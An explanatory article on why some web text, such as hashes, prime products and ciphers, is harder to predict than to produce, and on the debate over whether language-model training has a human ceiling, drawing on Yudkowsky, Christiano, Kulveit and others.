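# When text is harder to predict than to produce: hashes, ciphers and computed results in language-model training data

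## Background: next-token prediction, hashes and one-way functions

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text, given the text so far. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, much of it from the web, adjusting it until its probabilities fit the writing. Besides ordinary prose, web text includes source code, program logs, tables of calculated figures, and long strings of letters and digits that software prints to identify files. Some of this text is very easy to produce but extremely hard to predict. For example, a laptop can multiply two 300-digit prime numbers in a fraction of a second, but no published method recovers the two primes from their product in any practical time. If a web page prints the product before the primes, anything that predicts the page from left to right has to factor a number that the page's author got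 by multiplying.

A *predictor* is any system that assigns probabilities to the next piece of text. The *generator* is the person, program or physical process that produced the text.

### Tokens, forward passes and log loss

Language models handle text in tokens, which are chunks from a fixed list: common words, fragments of rarer words, punctuation marks, short runs of digits. To write something, a model assigns a probability to every token on the list, software draws one token according to those probabilities and appends it, and the cycle repeats. The probability of a whole text is then a product with one factor per token:

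$$p(x_1x_2x_3) = p(x_1)\,p(x_2 \mid x_1)\,p(x_3 \mid x_1x_2)$$

Every distribution over texts can be factored this way, but as Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling*, the factors aren't necessarily easy to work with. Even if a program can produce a whole string efficiently, there may be no efficient way to continue the string from its first half.

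A *forward pass* is the computation a model does to predict one token. Numbers representing the text so far pass through a stack of layers, each of which does arithmetic on the previous layer's output, and the last layer produces the probabilities. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, use the standard estimate of about 2N arithmetic operations per token for a model with N parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. A model with 10 billion parameters therefore does about 20 billion operations per token, whether the next token is the "of" in "United States of America" or the last digit of a long multiplication (the estimate leaves out some work that grows with the length of the preceding text). The number of layers is also fixed, which limits how many steps the model can do in sequence. A model can get around this limit by writing out intermediate steps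 before its answer, because each extra token adds a forward pass, but it can't do so when predicting a web page that gives only the answer.

During training nobody draws tokens from the model. The text already exists, and at each position the training program looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. The penalty is the *log loss*:

$$\text{loss} = -\log_2 P(\text{the token that came next})$$

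The loss is measured in bits when the logarithm is to base 2. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is", and a model gives probability 1/2 to "Canberra", 1/4 to "Sydney", and spreads the rest over other tokens. If "Canberra" comes next, the loss is 1 bit. If the page has "Sydney" by mistake, the loss is 2 bits. A token with probability 1/1,024 would have a loss of 10 bits, and a token with probability 1 would have a loss of zero. The training program then adjusts the parameters slightly to give the actual next token a little more probability. Because probabilities multiply along a text, the loss for a sentence or a whole file is the sum of the losses for its tokens.

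The formula depends only on the probability of the token that actually appears, not on how plausible the alternatives were or how much work the right answer required.

### Entropy as a floor

Some of this loss is unavoidable. For example, a text might list the flips of a coin that lands heads nine times in ten. A predictor that gives heads and tails equal probability has a loss of 1 bit on every flip. One that gives heads a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.15 bits on each head and 3.32 bits on each tail, an average of 0.47 bits per flip. No other choice of probabilities gives a lower average loss.

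That minimum is the Shannon entropy of the source, the average of log 1/P when P is the source's own probability for each outcome. If a predictor uses probabilities Q in place of P, its average loss is

$$H(P) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q)$$

where the second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the price of having the wrong probabilities. It is never negative, and it is zero only when Q equals P. (For the even-handed predictor of the biased coin it is 0.53 bits.) Hence the name *entropy floor*: the lowest average log loss that any predictor, however powerful, could reach on a text source. Finzi and colleagues describe the same fact from the other side, as the observation that the true generating process is a perfect model of itself and that no model can have a higher expected likelihood.

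"However powerful" matters in that definition because entropy does not depend on how much computation a prediction takes. The millionth decimal digit of π has zero entropy because it can only have one value. But a predictor that has not memorized the digit and cannot compute it within a forward pass can do no better than assign equal probability to all ten digits, for a loss of 3.3 bits. The entropy of a pair of items is also the same whichever item comes first, although predicting the pair can take far more computation in one order than in the other. Finzi and colleagues list this among the ways classical information theory does not match practice, and cryptography is one of their examples.

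### Hashes, preimages and one-way functions

A *hash function* turns a text of almost any length into a short string of fixed length. NIST's *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2012), from the United States' standards institute, specifies the ones in widest use. SHA-256, for instance, accepts any message shorter than 2<sup>64</sup> bits and returns 256 bits. The procedure is public and involves no secret. It pads the message, cuts it into blocks of 512 bits, and mixes each block into a running state by additions, rotations and bitwise logic. People usually write the result in hexadecimal, a notation with sixteen digits (0 to 9 and a to f) in which each digit stands for 4 bits. The SHA-256 hash of the three letters "abc" is

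`ba7816bf8f01cfea414140de5dae2223b00361a396177a9cb410ff61f20015ad`

and any change to the input, even of a single letter, will almost certainly give a different string with no visible relation to this one.

NIST calls its hash algorithms secure because it is computationally infeasible to find a message that has a given hash, or to find two different messages that share a hash. The input text is the *plaintext* (NIST calls it the "message"). Any input that produces a given output is a *preimage* of that output. There are far more possible messages than hashes, so a hash generally has many preimages, but finding even one is difficult.

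A hash protects only a plaintext that is hard to guess. Anyone can hash a guess and compare the result with the original hash, so finding a four-digit PIN from its hash takes at most 10,000 attempts. Finding a random 128-bit string the same way takes about 2<sup>127</sup> attempts on average, which is more than any computer can make.

A *one-way function* is a function f for which f(x) is easy to compute for every x, but a preimage of f(x) is hard to find when x is a random input. In the formal definition given by Finzi and colleagues, "easy" means that the running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the input length n, and "hard" means that every polynomial-time algorithm succeeds with a probability that shrinks faster than 1/n<sup>c</sup> for every constant c. This definition is about growing inputs, so it does not strictly apply to SHA-256, whose output is always 256 bits. When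 cryptographers call SHA-256 one-way, they mean that nobody has published a practical way to invert it despite long scrutiny. Multiplying two large primes is another candidate one-way function.

SHA-1 is an older member of the family with 160-bit outputs. Git's *hash function transition*, a planning document for the program that most software developers use to track versions of their code, reports a practical collision (two different files with the same SHA-1 hash) and concludes that SHA-1 is no longer cryptographically secure. A collision is much easier to find than a preimage, because the attacker chooses both files. Finding one doesn't help anyone recover the text behind a given SHA-1 hash, which is the only one of the two problems that matters for prediction.

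### Pseudorandomness, and a conjecture

A *pseudorandom generator* stretches a short random string, the seed, into a longer one that no efficient test can distinguish from truly random bits. Finzi and colleagues credit Yao with an equivalent definition that suits language models better, in which no efficient predictor can guess the next bit of the output from the bits before it noticeably better than chance.

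This opens a wide gap between the entropy floor and what a real predictor can reach. Let a generator turn a 256-bit seed into a million bits. The seed determines everything, so the output has at most 256 bits of entropy, and a predictor with unlimited computing power could find the seed by trying them all. An efficient predictor loses about 1 bit on every bit, a million in total. (Theorists measure how unpredictable the next token looks to an efficient predictor, summed over the text, by a quantity named *next-block pseudoentropy*.)

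A *pseudorandom function* uses a secret key. Someone without the key cannot efficiently distinguish it from a function whose outputs were chosen at random, even if they can choose inputs and see the outputs. One common way to generate pseudorandom numbers uses this idea. JAX, a numerical library popular in machine learning, encrypts the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on with a block cipher, a scheme that scrambles short blocks of data under a key, and uses the seed as the key. The outputs look random even though the inputs are consecutive integers.

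Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. A proof would also show that P differs from NP, which is a famous open problem in computer science. Pseudorandom generators exist if one-way functions do, and most of modern cryptography rests on the same assumption. Arnon and colleagues consider the opposite hypothesis, that every efficient function can be inverted on typical inputs, and call it unreasonable because "it would forbid cryptography". They then add, in brackets, "We may be in for surprises!" Decades of failed attacks are good evidence that one-way functions exist, but any statement that a predictor *cannot* invert a hash is still a conjecture.

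### Encodings and ciphers

Plenty of text looks random but isn't. An *encoding*, for example, rewrites data in another alphabet by a public rule, usually so that it can pass through a system that accepts only certain characters. The most common encoding on the web is base64, which *The Base16, Base32, and Base64 Data Encodings* (Josefsson, 2006) sets out as an internet standard. Base64 splits every three bytes (24 bits) into four groups of six bits and replaces each group with a character from a table of 64. The letters "foo" are 01100110 01101111 01101111 in binary. Regrouped, they become 011001 100110 111101 101111, or the numbers 25, 38, 61 and 47, which the table maps to Z, m, 9 and v. The whole string "foobar" becomes "Zm9vYmFy", and anyone with the table can decode it. Josefsson warns that the encoding visually hides passwords but provides no "computational confidentiality", and mentions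 users who revealed a password in a bug report because they thought the encoding protected it.

A *cipher* scrambles text using a key. Anyone with the key can quickly recover the plaintext, and with a good modern cipher nobody else can. Old ciphers are much weaker. For example, a cipher that shifts every letter by a fixed number of places has only 25 keys to try. Unlike a cipher, a hash has no decoding procedure for anyone.

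The difference between encoding and encryption matters more for prediction than how garbled the text looks. Base64 adds no entropy, so a base64 copy of an English sentence has the same entropy floor as the original. Well-encrypted text under an unknown key has no regularity that an efficient predictor could use.

### What a random-looking string costs

Suppose a predictor reaches a string of hexadecimal digits and has no information about which digits will come. The best it can do is give each of the sixteen probability 1/16, at a loss of log<sub>2</sub> 16 = 4 bits per digit. Git names every saved version of a project, a "commit", by 40 hexadecimal digits if it uses SHA-1 and by 64 if it uses SHA-256. The bill is therefore:

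| String | Hexadecimal digits | Loss under uniform guessing |
|---|---|---|
| One digit | 1 | 4 bits |
| Git commit identifier (SHA-1) | 40 | 160 bits |
| SHA-256 hash | 64 | 256 bits |

The total number of bits doesn't depend on how the string is split into tokens. If each token covers two digits, the commit identifier has 20 tokens at 8 bits each, which is still 160 bits. That equals the total for 160 ordinary tokens to which the model gave a probability of one half each. The longer identifiers will become more common, since Git plans to make SHA-256 the default for new projects in version 3.0. GitLab's *What's new in Git 2.56.0?* (2026) gives spring 2027 as the release date for that version.

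A model can still reduce its loss on hashes by learning their format. If it has not learned the format and puts half its probability on characters that never occur in a hash, its loss is 5 bits per digit, or 200 bits for the whole identifier. Learning that only sixteen characters are possible, and that they are equally likely, lowers this to 160 bits. The loss on a new identifier then stays at 160 bits unless the earlier text helps predict it and the model can use that help. When an identifier is repeated on a page, the model can copy it with almost no loss. Loss is also close to zero on strings the model has memorized, which may well include the hash of "abc" above, a standard test value that many pages reproduce.

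### The claim of a human ceiling

Yudkowsky wrote *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) against the common view that language models can't surpass the people who wrote their training text, and pairs of hashes and plaintexts are among his examples. People who hold that view reason that the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match those of whoever wrote the text, so the best possible model is a perfect imitation of its authors. A comment under the essay claims that GPTs, the family of language models behind ChatGPT, "will cap out at human capabilities because humans generated the training data".

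Finzi and colleagues argue that a predictor with limited computation may have to find regularities that the process generating its data never used. For such predictors, they reject the assumption that a model cannot extract more structure from data than went into making it. Researchers often assume this of any generating process, human or not, because the process is already a perfect model of its data.

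Under the ceiling claim, a model cannot have an ability that none of the people who wrote its training text had. This is easy to confuse with the plainly false claim that a model cannot do more than any single author could. A model that has processed the writing of chemists, lawyers and Finnish grammarians can answer questions that no single one of them could.

Next-token prediction is only one stage of training. Developers then fine-tune their models on chosen examples and adjust them by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of answers steer the model. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, credits the journalist Kelsey Piper with a good account of why this makes "next-token predictor" an incomplete description. The later stages have different objectives, so a limit on how well a model can predict the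 next token, if there is one, would not automatically apply to them.

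## The argument that predicting text has no human ceiling

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, bases the argument of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* on two premises. The first is that the log loss rewards only the probability given to the token that came next. The second is that some text, such as a product printed before its prime factors, comes from a process that is easier to run than to predict. He writes that there is no law that "a predictor only needs to be as intelligent as the generator".

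A model with exactly the abilities of the people who wrote its training text would therefore still have a loss above the entropy floor, and more ability could lower it. Yudkowsky doesn't state the condition that the loss has to be avoidable. No amount of ability lowers the loss on a fair coin flip, so the argument needs cases where the earlier text carries information about the next token that a human-level predictor can't extract.

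People do hold the view he attacks. BabyBeluga, a commenter on the essay, reports talking with skilled Google engineers who thought that even huge networks could not surpass human level because the internet is at human level, and says the hash example changed their minds. In *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, a newsletter post against the same view, the writer admits to having long been confused on this point too.

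### Yudkowsky's examples

The clearest example is a product of two primes followed by its factors, such as "8633, 89, 97". To predict 89, a model has to factor 8633 or have memorized the answer. Predicting 97 after that takes only a division. Factoring is easy for a number this small, but Yudkowsky says that GPT won't manage primes of any significant size. He is describing what would lower the loss, whether or not a model will learn to do it.

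Suppose a list gives hashes, each followed by its plaintext, and each plaintext is a random password of eight characters from an alphabet of 64. A predictor that can't use the hash loses 6 bits per character, or 48 bits per password. Almost certainly, only one such password has the given hash, so a predictor that could invert the hash would avoid nearly all of this loss. Whoever made the list didn't need to invert any hashes, because they had the passwords before they computed the hashes.

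Yudkowsky's other examples mix what is hard to work out with what nobody could know. The experiment is part of what generates the results section of a scientific paper. Researchers who test a drug can count how many patients recovered, but a model that reaches that count after processing the methods section has to forecast it. The same is true of a news story about a particular day's events. Yudkowsky borrows a phrase here from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who described learning to predict text as learning to predict "the causal processes of which the text is a shadow". But the methods section doesn't determine how many patients recover. A predictor who knew far more pharmacology than the researchers could narrow the range and lower the loss, but only down to a floor set by chance.

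Yudkowsky also uses human errors as an example. Suppose a pupil writes 17 + 25 = 32, forgetting to carry the one. A model gets a low loss here only if it gives 32 a high probability, so training favours models that can tell when a writer will make a mistake. He compares such a model to an actress who knows someone well enough to guess their mistakes but is less error-prone than they are. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, answered that the simplest way to predict a systematic error is often to reproduce the process behind it, and that random errors are as hard to predict as lottery numbers. On his account, a model needs no more arithmetic than the pupil has to get to 32. It is harder to work out from the earlier lines that this writer forgets to carry. Yudkowsky likewise thinks it takes more work to identify exactly who is writing than to behave like them afterwards.

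Yudkowsky pushes this to an extreme with a person who makes up nonsense words, as in "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo". He imagines a mind that has read everything this person ever posted and gives "mongo" a probability of 20%. Its loss on that word would be 2.3 bits, while a predictor with a million equally likely candidates would lose about 20. He doesn't claim that GPTs are close to this level. Kulveit placed any mind that could do it among "weird and incomprehensible Gods". It is far from clear that a person's old posts contain enough information to predict their nonsense words that well.

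The last group of examples is about time. Much of the text on the internet took hours or days to revise. A songwriter may cross out ten versions of a rhyme and publish only the eleventh. Yudkowsky guessed that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model when the essay appeared, had about 200 serial steps in which to predict that rhyme. (His example was a rap battle, and commenters pointed out that people also rap live.) A model with all of the songwriter's skill but less time would still have avoidable loss here.

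### Predicting a particular text and producing a realistic one

Yudkowsky generalizes from these cases that predicting a particular text takes more intelligence than producing a realistic one. He contrasts next-token prediction with a generative adversarial network, or GAN, in which one network, the generator, makes up samples and another, the discriminator, tries to tell them from real ones. The generator improves by learning to fool the discriminator. To make up a convincing line for a list of hashes and plaintexts, the generator can pick any plaintext, hash it, and print the hash first. A discriminator that can compute the hash will find that the two match. A next-token predictor is given the hash and has to predict the plaintext that somebody else picked.

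Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied under *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that a *conditional* GAN, which has to complete a given text in a way that looks human, has an even harder task than a next-token predictor. Christiano didn't give his reasons, but the hash list suggests one. If the first network receives a hash and has to supply the rest of the line, it has to find the right plaintext and can no longer choose a convenient one. It also has to commit to a single password, which will be wrong practically every time, and the discriminator can check it. A predictor can instead spread its probability evenly over all the eight-character passwords and lose 48 bits.

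So Yudkowsky's contrast holds for GANs that generate text from scratch, and it comes more from starting from scratch than from the training method. Arnon and colleagues made the same point without relying on GANs, observing that a string can be easy to produce whole and hard to continue from its first half.

Christiano also questioned the word "imitators" in the title. He guessed, without much confidence, that more than half the time, people who talk about imitation in machine learning mean next-token predictors, not GANs. In that usage a predictor is an imitator, so many readers wouldn't recognize the contrast the title draws between them.

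### Earlier arguments about imitation

Yudkowsky had made part of the argument in 2018, when he wrote that it is easier to build a Go program that beats Shusaku, a nineteenth-century Japanese master, than one whose play a scholar couldn't tell from his. A program could be as good as Shusaku in many ways, perhaps only one of which would be indistinguishable from his play. Similarly, a person is much smarter than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. However, the calculator example also shows a weakness in the argument. The person fails because they are too slow and inaccurate at arithmetic, so a task can be beyond human ability without requiring what most people would call greater intelligence.

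In *Against mimicry*, an earlier essay on his AI control blog, Christiano asked what happens when a machine tries to copy a human and can't. His example is a person who teaches a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds in 95% of trials, taking about three seconds, and in the rest the pile collapses. The robot can also stack the blocks, but it takes ten seconds, and it can knock them over almost exactly as the person does. By many natural measures, the robot's best imitation is to fail every time, because failing matches the person in 5% of trials and stacking the blocks slowly never does.

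The choice of measure matters here. One of those Christiano mentions is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and his result holds if the robot's behaviour comes first in the formula:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{robot} \,\|\, \text{human}) = \log_2 \frac{1}{0.05} \approx 4.3 \text{ bits}$$

for a robot that always fails. For a robot that ever stacks slowly the divergence is infinite, since the human never does that. Log loss puts the source first, and by that measure both robots do infinitely badly, because neither gives any probability to a three-second success. Christiano's conclusion covers both measures. He argues that the behaviour of such a system depends on how it approximates an objective that it can't fully meet. The same is true of a language model faced with a hash it can't invert. Knowing that an inverter would have the lowest loss doesn't tell anyone what a model that falls short will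 learn to do.

### Chess games and the universe behind the text

Cleo Nardo argued against the human ceiling using a different kind of text in *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities? No.*, which *LLM cognition is probably not human-like* recommends along with Yudkowsky's essay. The internet contains many games between copies of Stockfish, a chess program that plays far better than any person. A model that could play at Stockfish's level would predict those moves better and so have a lower loss, even if a human typed up the games. Nardo therefore rejects the assumption that a model of human writing only needs to model humans. He suggests imagining that the whole universe wrote the internet, and that humans are only the parts of it that touch the keyboard. Like Yudkowsky, Nardo doesn't claim that any GPT will learn to play this well.

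The chess example needs a weaker premise than the primes example because Stockfish already plays better than any human. A model trained on its games could therefore surpass every human at chess without surpassing Stockfish. This is enough to refute the claim of a human ceiling, but it leaves open whether training could ever push a model to surpass whatever produced its text. Only examples like the primes and hashes, where text is harder to predict than to produce, bear on that question.

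A commenter called titotal objected that a future GPT trained only on chess games between humans would put its effort into modelling how Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, would think in a given position, and that today's Stockfish, a chess engine, would still easily beat it. The objection is reasonable if every page lists the moves in the order the players made them. Another commenter, Tom Shlomi, replied that many texts give the outcome before the events that led to it.

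In the essay *Simulators* (2022), a writer who goes by janus claims more generally that the upper limit on what a model can learn from records of behaviour is "the conditional structure of the universe implicated by their sum", rather than the most capable individual on record. In other words, a large collection of records contains evidence about what follows from what, and a learner can combine that evidence even if nobody in the records ever did. For example, ten thousand amateur weather diaries might support a better forecast than any of the diarists could make. janus adds that extracting this knowledge may not be easy. The claim is about the information in the records, so it supports the case for results sections and news more than the case for primes, where the product contains all the necessary information and the only difficulty is the computation.

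Yudkowsky and janus disagree less than their wording suggests. Yudkowsky ends his essay by denying that GPTs are simulators, and janus pointed out in reply that a predictor becomes a simulator once software draws tokens from it in a loop. Davis, in a comment on *Simulators*, agrees with Yudkowsky that language models are predictors and probably don't work by stepping a simulation forward in time, but thinks janus captured the most surprising recent development in AI.

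### Three conclusions with different support

Yudkowsky draws three conclusions from his examples, and they need different premises.

- *The training objective has no human ceiling.* This needs only the log loss and some text with avoidable loss that human ability can't remove. The list of primes is enough.
- *The task is "harder than being an actual human".* Yudkowsky calls this "naked mathematical truth". It also needs some scale on which to compare predicting text with being a person.
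- *It would be surprising if GPTs ended up thinking the way humans do.* This needs a link between the task a system trains on and the way it comes to think, and it assumes that training gets far enough for the difference to show.

Hardly anyone commenting on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* disputes that the objective has no human ceiling. Kulveit, the essay's sharpest critic in the comments, calls it clearly true that the task is of unlimited difficulty in the limit. One defender also claims that the gradient of the loss, the direction in which training adjusts the parameters, points toward more-than-human ability even when a model is already at human level. The examples don't establish this, because they show only that a lower loss is possible, which doesn't guarantee that some small adjustment to the model leads toward it.

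A reviewer of the essay later objected on the same forum that by 2024 the question no longer mattered much in practice, because developers were also using synthetic data and human feedback. This objection doesn't affect the argument's validity for the prediction stage.

### Whether being human is an easier task

Kulveit mainly objects to the comparison with being human, because brains predict too. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* gives a longer account of this idea, which neuroscientists call predictive coding. The brain constantly predicts what it will sense next and adjusts its connections toward whatever would have predicted it better. If there is no limit on how well the brain has to predict, this task is as open-ended as predicting the internet. Kulveit mentions a friend who worked on the data that led to the detection of the Higgs boson and needed a mental model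 of what enormous numbers of particle collisions would produce. If that work counts as part of being human, then being human, like predicting text, is a task that can demand more than human ability.

Yudkowsky answered that he meant "being an actual human is not enough to solve GPT's task". A person who took the model's place and tried to predict the primes would fail. He said he hadn't compared GPT's task with every kind of work a brain could be regarded as doing.

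Kulveit replied that the comparison still looked to him like a "type error", a programmer's term for mistakes such as adding a number to a word, because a task has no definite difficulty until someone says how well it has to be done. He grants that predicting the signals from one's own retina well enough to function as a typical human is easier than predicting the internet almost perfectly, but he finds this uninformative. At the levels real systems reach, neither task is clearly harder, since GPT-4 would fail at the human's task and humans would fail to predict text as well as GPT-4 does. A phone can store a 50,000-digit number that no person could memorize, but nobody concludes that the phone is more capable than its owner.

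Christiano also thought that Yudkowsky's claim was not "totally meaningful". A perfect loss is far out of reach, he said, and matching GPT-4's actual loss is probably much easier than doing what humans do as well as they do it. (He compared the situation to a game of rock-paper-scissors in which the opponent's move arrives in advance but encrypted.)

In a further reply, Yudkowsky said he had only been answering people who think training on human text can't produce abilities that humans lack. He agreed that the broader comparison, between prediction in the abstract and the tasks humans evolved to solve, would be false, and said he hadn't meant to make it. The reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* suspected a motte-and-bailey, in which a writer makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. The modest claim follows from Yudkowsky's examples, but it amounts to little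 more than that the objective has no human ceiling, and nothing in the essay supports the bolder one.

### Whether trained models would think unlike humans

Yudkowsky bases his prediction about how models will think on their task being both "different from and harder than" the task of being human. The same reviewer noticed that only the difference matters, since a different but easier task would also be a reason to expect different thinking.

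Some evidence suggests that a model's reasoning differs from a person's in its details. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* describes research by Anthropic on how its model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. Claude has to track how many characters the line already contains. It represents this count as a position along a helix in a six-dimensional space, and compares counts by rotating one helix against another. No person would describe counting characters that way. But the essay also cites work on the brain cells that track location, which seem to use high-dimensional doughnut shapes that people aren't aware of. Human thought is also strange at that level, so the helices don't settle whether a model's reasoning resembles a person's in steps such as carrying the one.

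Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that people should expect GPTs to think in ways very unlike humans. But he asks whether a model does its most useful thinking *in order to* predict what a human would write, or *by* predicting what a human would write, which can't be answered from the loss function. One test is to ask a model for the outcome of a news story directly, then ask it to predict how a person would reason about the outcome step by step. If the second method gives better answers, some of the model's ability comes from copying human steps, which work for the model for the same reasons they work for people. Christiano thought that each method would do better in some respects, since models have tacit knowledge about news stories that people lack, but that copying human reasoning was the most useful way to apply models to most economically relevant work. A model close to a perfect loss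 would have almost no use for human steps. But he expected AI to transform the world well before any model got that close, so the question has to be settled by experiment for the models that matter.

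## Four reasons a token can be unpredictable

Yudkowsky's argument needs text on which a more capable predictor would have a lower loss. A predictor can do badly on a token for four different reasons, and more capability doesn't help with the first in this list:

- *Informational barrier*: the text so far does not determine the next token. A coin flip is the simplest case.
- *Inversion barrier*: the text so far determines the next token, but finding it means inverting a function that is hard to invert. Two large primes that follow their product are an example.
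- *Evaluation barrier*: the next token follows from an easy function, but computing it takes more steps than one forward pass allows.
- *Learning barrier*: a network that predicts the token exists and is small enough, but training on examples does not find it.

Hashes can involve all four reasons. If the plaintext comes before the hash, the predictor has to compute the hash, which may take too many steps or may be something it never learns in training. If the hash comes first, the predictor has to invert it. In either order, whichever comes first is usually hard to predict because the earlier text doesn't contain enough information to determine which plaintext somebody chose.

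### A password and its hash in both orders

Suppose a program picks a password at random from a public list of 2<sup>20</sup> candidates, about a million, and prints it with its SHA-256 hash. Only the choice of password is random, so the pair has 20 bits of entropy. The candidates almost certainly all have different hashes, so the hash alone also has 20 bits of entropy, although it is 256 bits long.

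Three predictors have the list and the format of the page. The guesser can't compute SHA-256. The hasher can compute the hash of a given plaintext but can't search through candidates. The searcher can hash every candidate on the list. The table gives their losses when the password comes before the hash (*input-first order*) and when the hash comes first (*output-first order*).

| Predictor | Input-first order | Output-first order |
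|---|---|---|
| Guesser | 20 + 256 = 276 bits | 256 + 20 = 276 bits |
| Hasher | 20 + 0 = 20 bits | 256 + 20 = 276 bits |
| Searcher | 20 + 0 = 20 bits | 20 + 0 = 20 bits |

The guesser gives each password a probability of 1 in 2<sup>20</sup> and has a loss of 4 bits on each of the hash's 64 digits, whether the password or the hash comes first. When the password comes first, 256 of the guesser's 276 bits of loss are avoidable. They come from an evaluation barrier or a learning barrier, and nobody could tell which from the loss alone.

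The hasher avoids those 256 bits when the input comes first, but its ability to hash doesn't help when the output comes first. It must then predict the hash without the plaintext, and afterwards it can't determine which candidate password produced that hash.

The searcher hashes the whole list in advance, so it can limit its predictions to a million possible strings. In output-first order, it loses about 19 bits on the first five digits, each of which rules out about fifteen-sixteenths of the remaining candidates. On average, about one wrong candidate remains after those digits, and another digit or two usually eliminates it. The searcher then predicts the rest of the hash and the password with no further loss.

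The inversion barrier therefore adds 256 bits to the hasher's loss, 20 on the password and 236 on the hash. Those 236 bits are avoidable because anyone who could find the password from the first few digits of the hash could compute the rest. Most of the avoidable loss in this example is on the hash, whereas Yudkowsky presents the plaintext as the part that is hard to predict.

A laptop can hash a million passwords in about a second, so a predictor could find which password in a list that size produced a given hash by trying them all. If the program picked a random 128-bit string instead, nobody could build a predictor that tried every string. The entropy would be 128 bits in either order, but a predictor that can only compute hashes would have a loss of 128 bits if the string came first and 384 bits if the hash came first. Finzi and colleagues define a *time-bounded entropy*, roughly the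 loss of the best predictor that runs within a time limit, and prove that it depends on the order in this way if certain one-way functions exist.

### Which barrier a real hash meets

Hashes and keys in real text are harder to sort, because the page often leaves out part of the input.

| Text | Barrier | What would lower the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Password, then its hash with a hidden random salt | Informational, then inversion | Seeing the salt |
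| Git commit identifier in a bug report | Informational | Seeing everything that went into the commit |
| Session key in a log | Informational | An earlier copy of the key |
| Hash of the empty string | None for a model that has memorized it | Meeting it often in training |
| Hash, then a dictionary password | Inversion, but a weak one | Trying a list of common passwords |

A *salt* is a random string that a website adds to a password before hashing it, so that two users with the same password get different hashes. Suppose a page gives a password and its 256-bit hash but leaves out a 128-bit salt. No predictor can do better than chance on roughly the first half of the hash, since there are 2<sup>128</sup> possible salts and the page gives no evidence about which one was used. But those 128 bits are about enough to identify the salt, so a predictor with unlimited computing power could work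 out the second half. The entropy floor is therefore 128 bits, but any practical predictor has a loss of 256 bits.

Git computes a commit's identifier from a record that includes a hash covering all the project's files, the previous commit's identifier, the author's name, a message and the time to the second. A bug report that mentions the commit contains almost none of this. If the report gave everything except the time of day, a program could try all 86,400 possible seconds. But the files are missing too, and the uncertainty about their contents far exceeds the identifier's 160 bits, so no model could predict any part of it, however capable.

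A *session key* is a temporary key that two computers use to encrypt one conversation. If software draws the key at random, the barrier to predicting it is informational. But suppose a pseudorandom generator produced thousands of keys from one seed, and a log lists them all. The first few keys then determine the rest, so the barrier to predicting the later ones is inversion.

The SHA-256 hash of the empty string begins `e3b0c442`, and it appears wherever software hashes an empty file. A model that has memorized the hash can complete it after a few digits. It can also predict the words "empty file" after the hash by recalling that they appear together, without inverting the hash function.

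A dictionary password is one that appears on lists of common passwords. If a list has 100,000 equally likely passwords, each has about 17 bits of entropy, and a cracking program can try them all in a fraction of a second. A model may also memorize some password-hash pairs from pages that print common passwords next to their unsalted hashes.

Most hashes in ordinary text are probably like the Git identifier. Software prints a hash to identify a file or a version without reproducing it, so the page usually leaves out the input needed to predict the hash. For example, a download page may print the hash of a two-gigabyte file but only link to the file. A model could in principle compute the hash if it had memorized the file, but it would have to memorize all two gigabytes. Finzi and colleagues use configuration files full of random access keys, file paths and hashes as an example of text with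 almost nothing to learn. Greater intelligence would not lower the loss on these strings, so they don't support Yudkowsky's argument. The argument depends on pages that print both the hash and the plaintext, such as programming tutorials, published test values and leaked password lists.

### The same computation for every token

The evaluation barrier can arise even when nothing is secret and no input is missing. Marcus, who had built AI systems for high-frequency trading, explained this in a 2023 forum post, *llms and computation complexity*, by comparing two sentences that each end in a blank. The first blank is the last word of "the United States of America". The second is the result of applying SHA-1 to "abc123", then to each successive result, for a total of 500 times. A language model does the same amount of computation for either blank, although the first requires only a little general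 knowledge and the second requires 500 hashes in sequence.

Marcus concluded that a language model can't fill in the second blank. If it could, he reasoned, every problem would be solvable in constant time, which is provably false. He used this to argue against the idea that training on the internet leads to superintelligence. He agreed that a perfect predictor of the internet would have to be superintelligent, but thought a language model could never be one.

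A commenter replied that a large enough network could contain a circuit for SHA-1, repeated 500 times. It would work for inputs up to a certain length, and longer inputs would need a larger network, so this wouldn't imply that every problem can be solved in constant time. Marcus accepted this. Another reply was that the network still has to grow as fast as the problem does, and that GPT isn't big enough. Someone also proposed the more careful claim that no economically feasible model can solve problems of a given kind above a certain size. This version is the one worth keeping because it depends on how large a model anyone can afford to build.

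Marcus's own experiments with GPT-4 are weaker evidence than his example. The model could multiply a 3×3 matrix by itself when it wrote out the steps, but it got every entry wrong when it had to answer immediately. Marcus took this as a sign of the limit on computation. But the calculation needs only 27 multiplications and 18 additions, and a forward pass in a large model does billions of operations. GPT-4 more likely failed because training hadn't taught it to do this in one pass.

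One commenter compared intermediate steps to people writing things down, and thought Marcus was too dismissive of them. But these steps don't help in training on a page that gives only the result of the 500 hashes.

### Rounds and layers

Whether a model can do a calculation in one forward pass depends heavily on how many of the steps have to happen one after another. SHA-256 mixes each block of input in 64 rounds, and each round needs the result of the one before. The largest model in DeepSeek's technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) has 1.6 trillion parameters but only 61 layers. If each layer did one round, the model would run out of layers three rounds before finishing one block.

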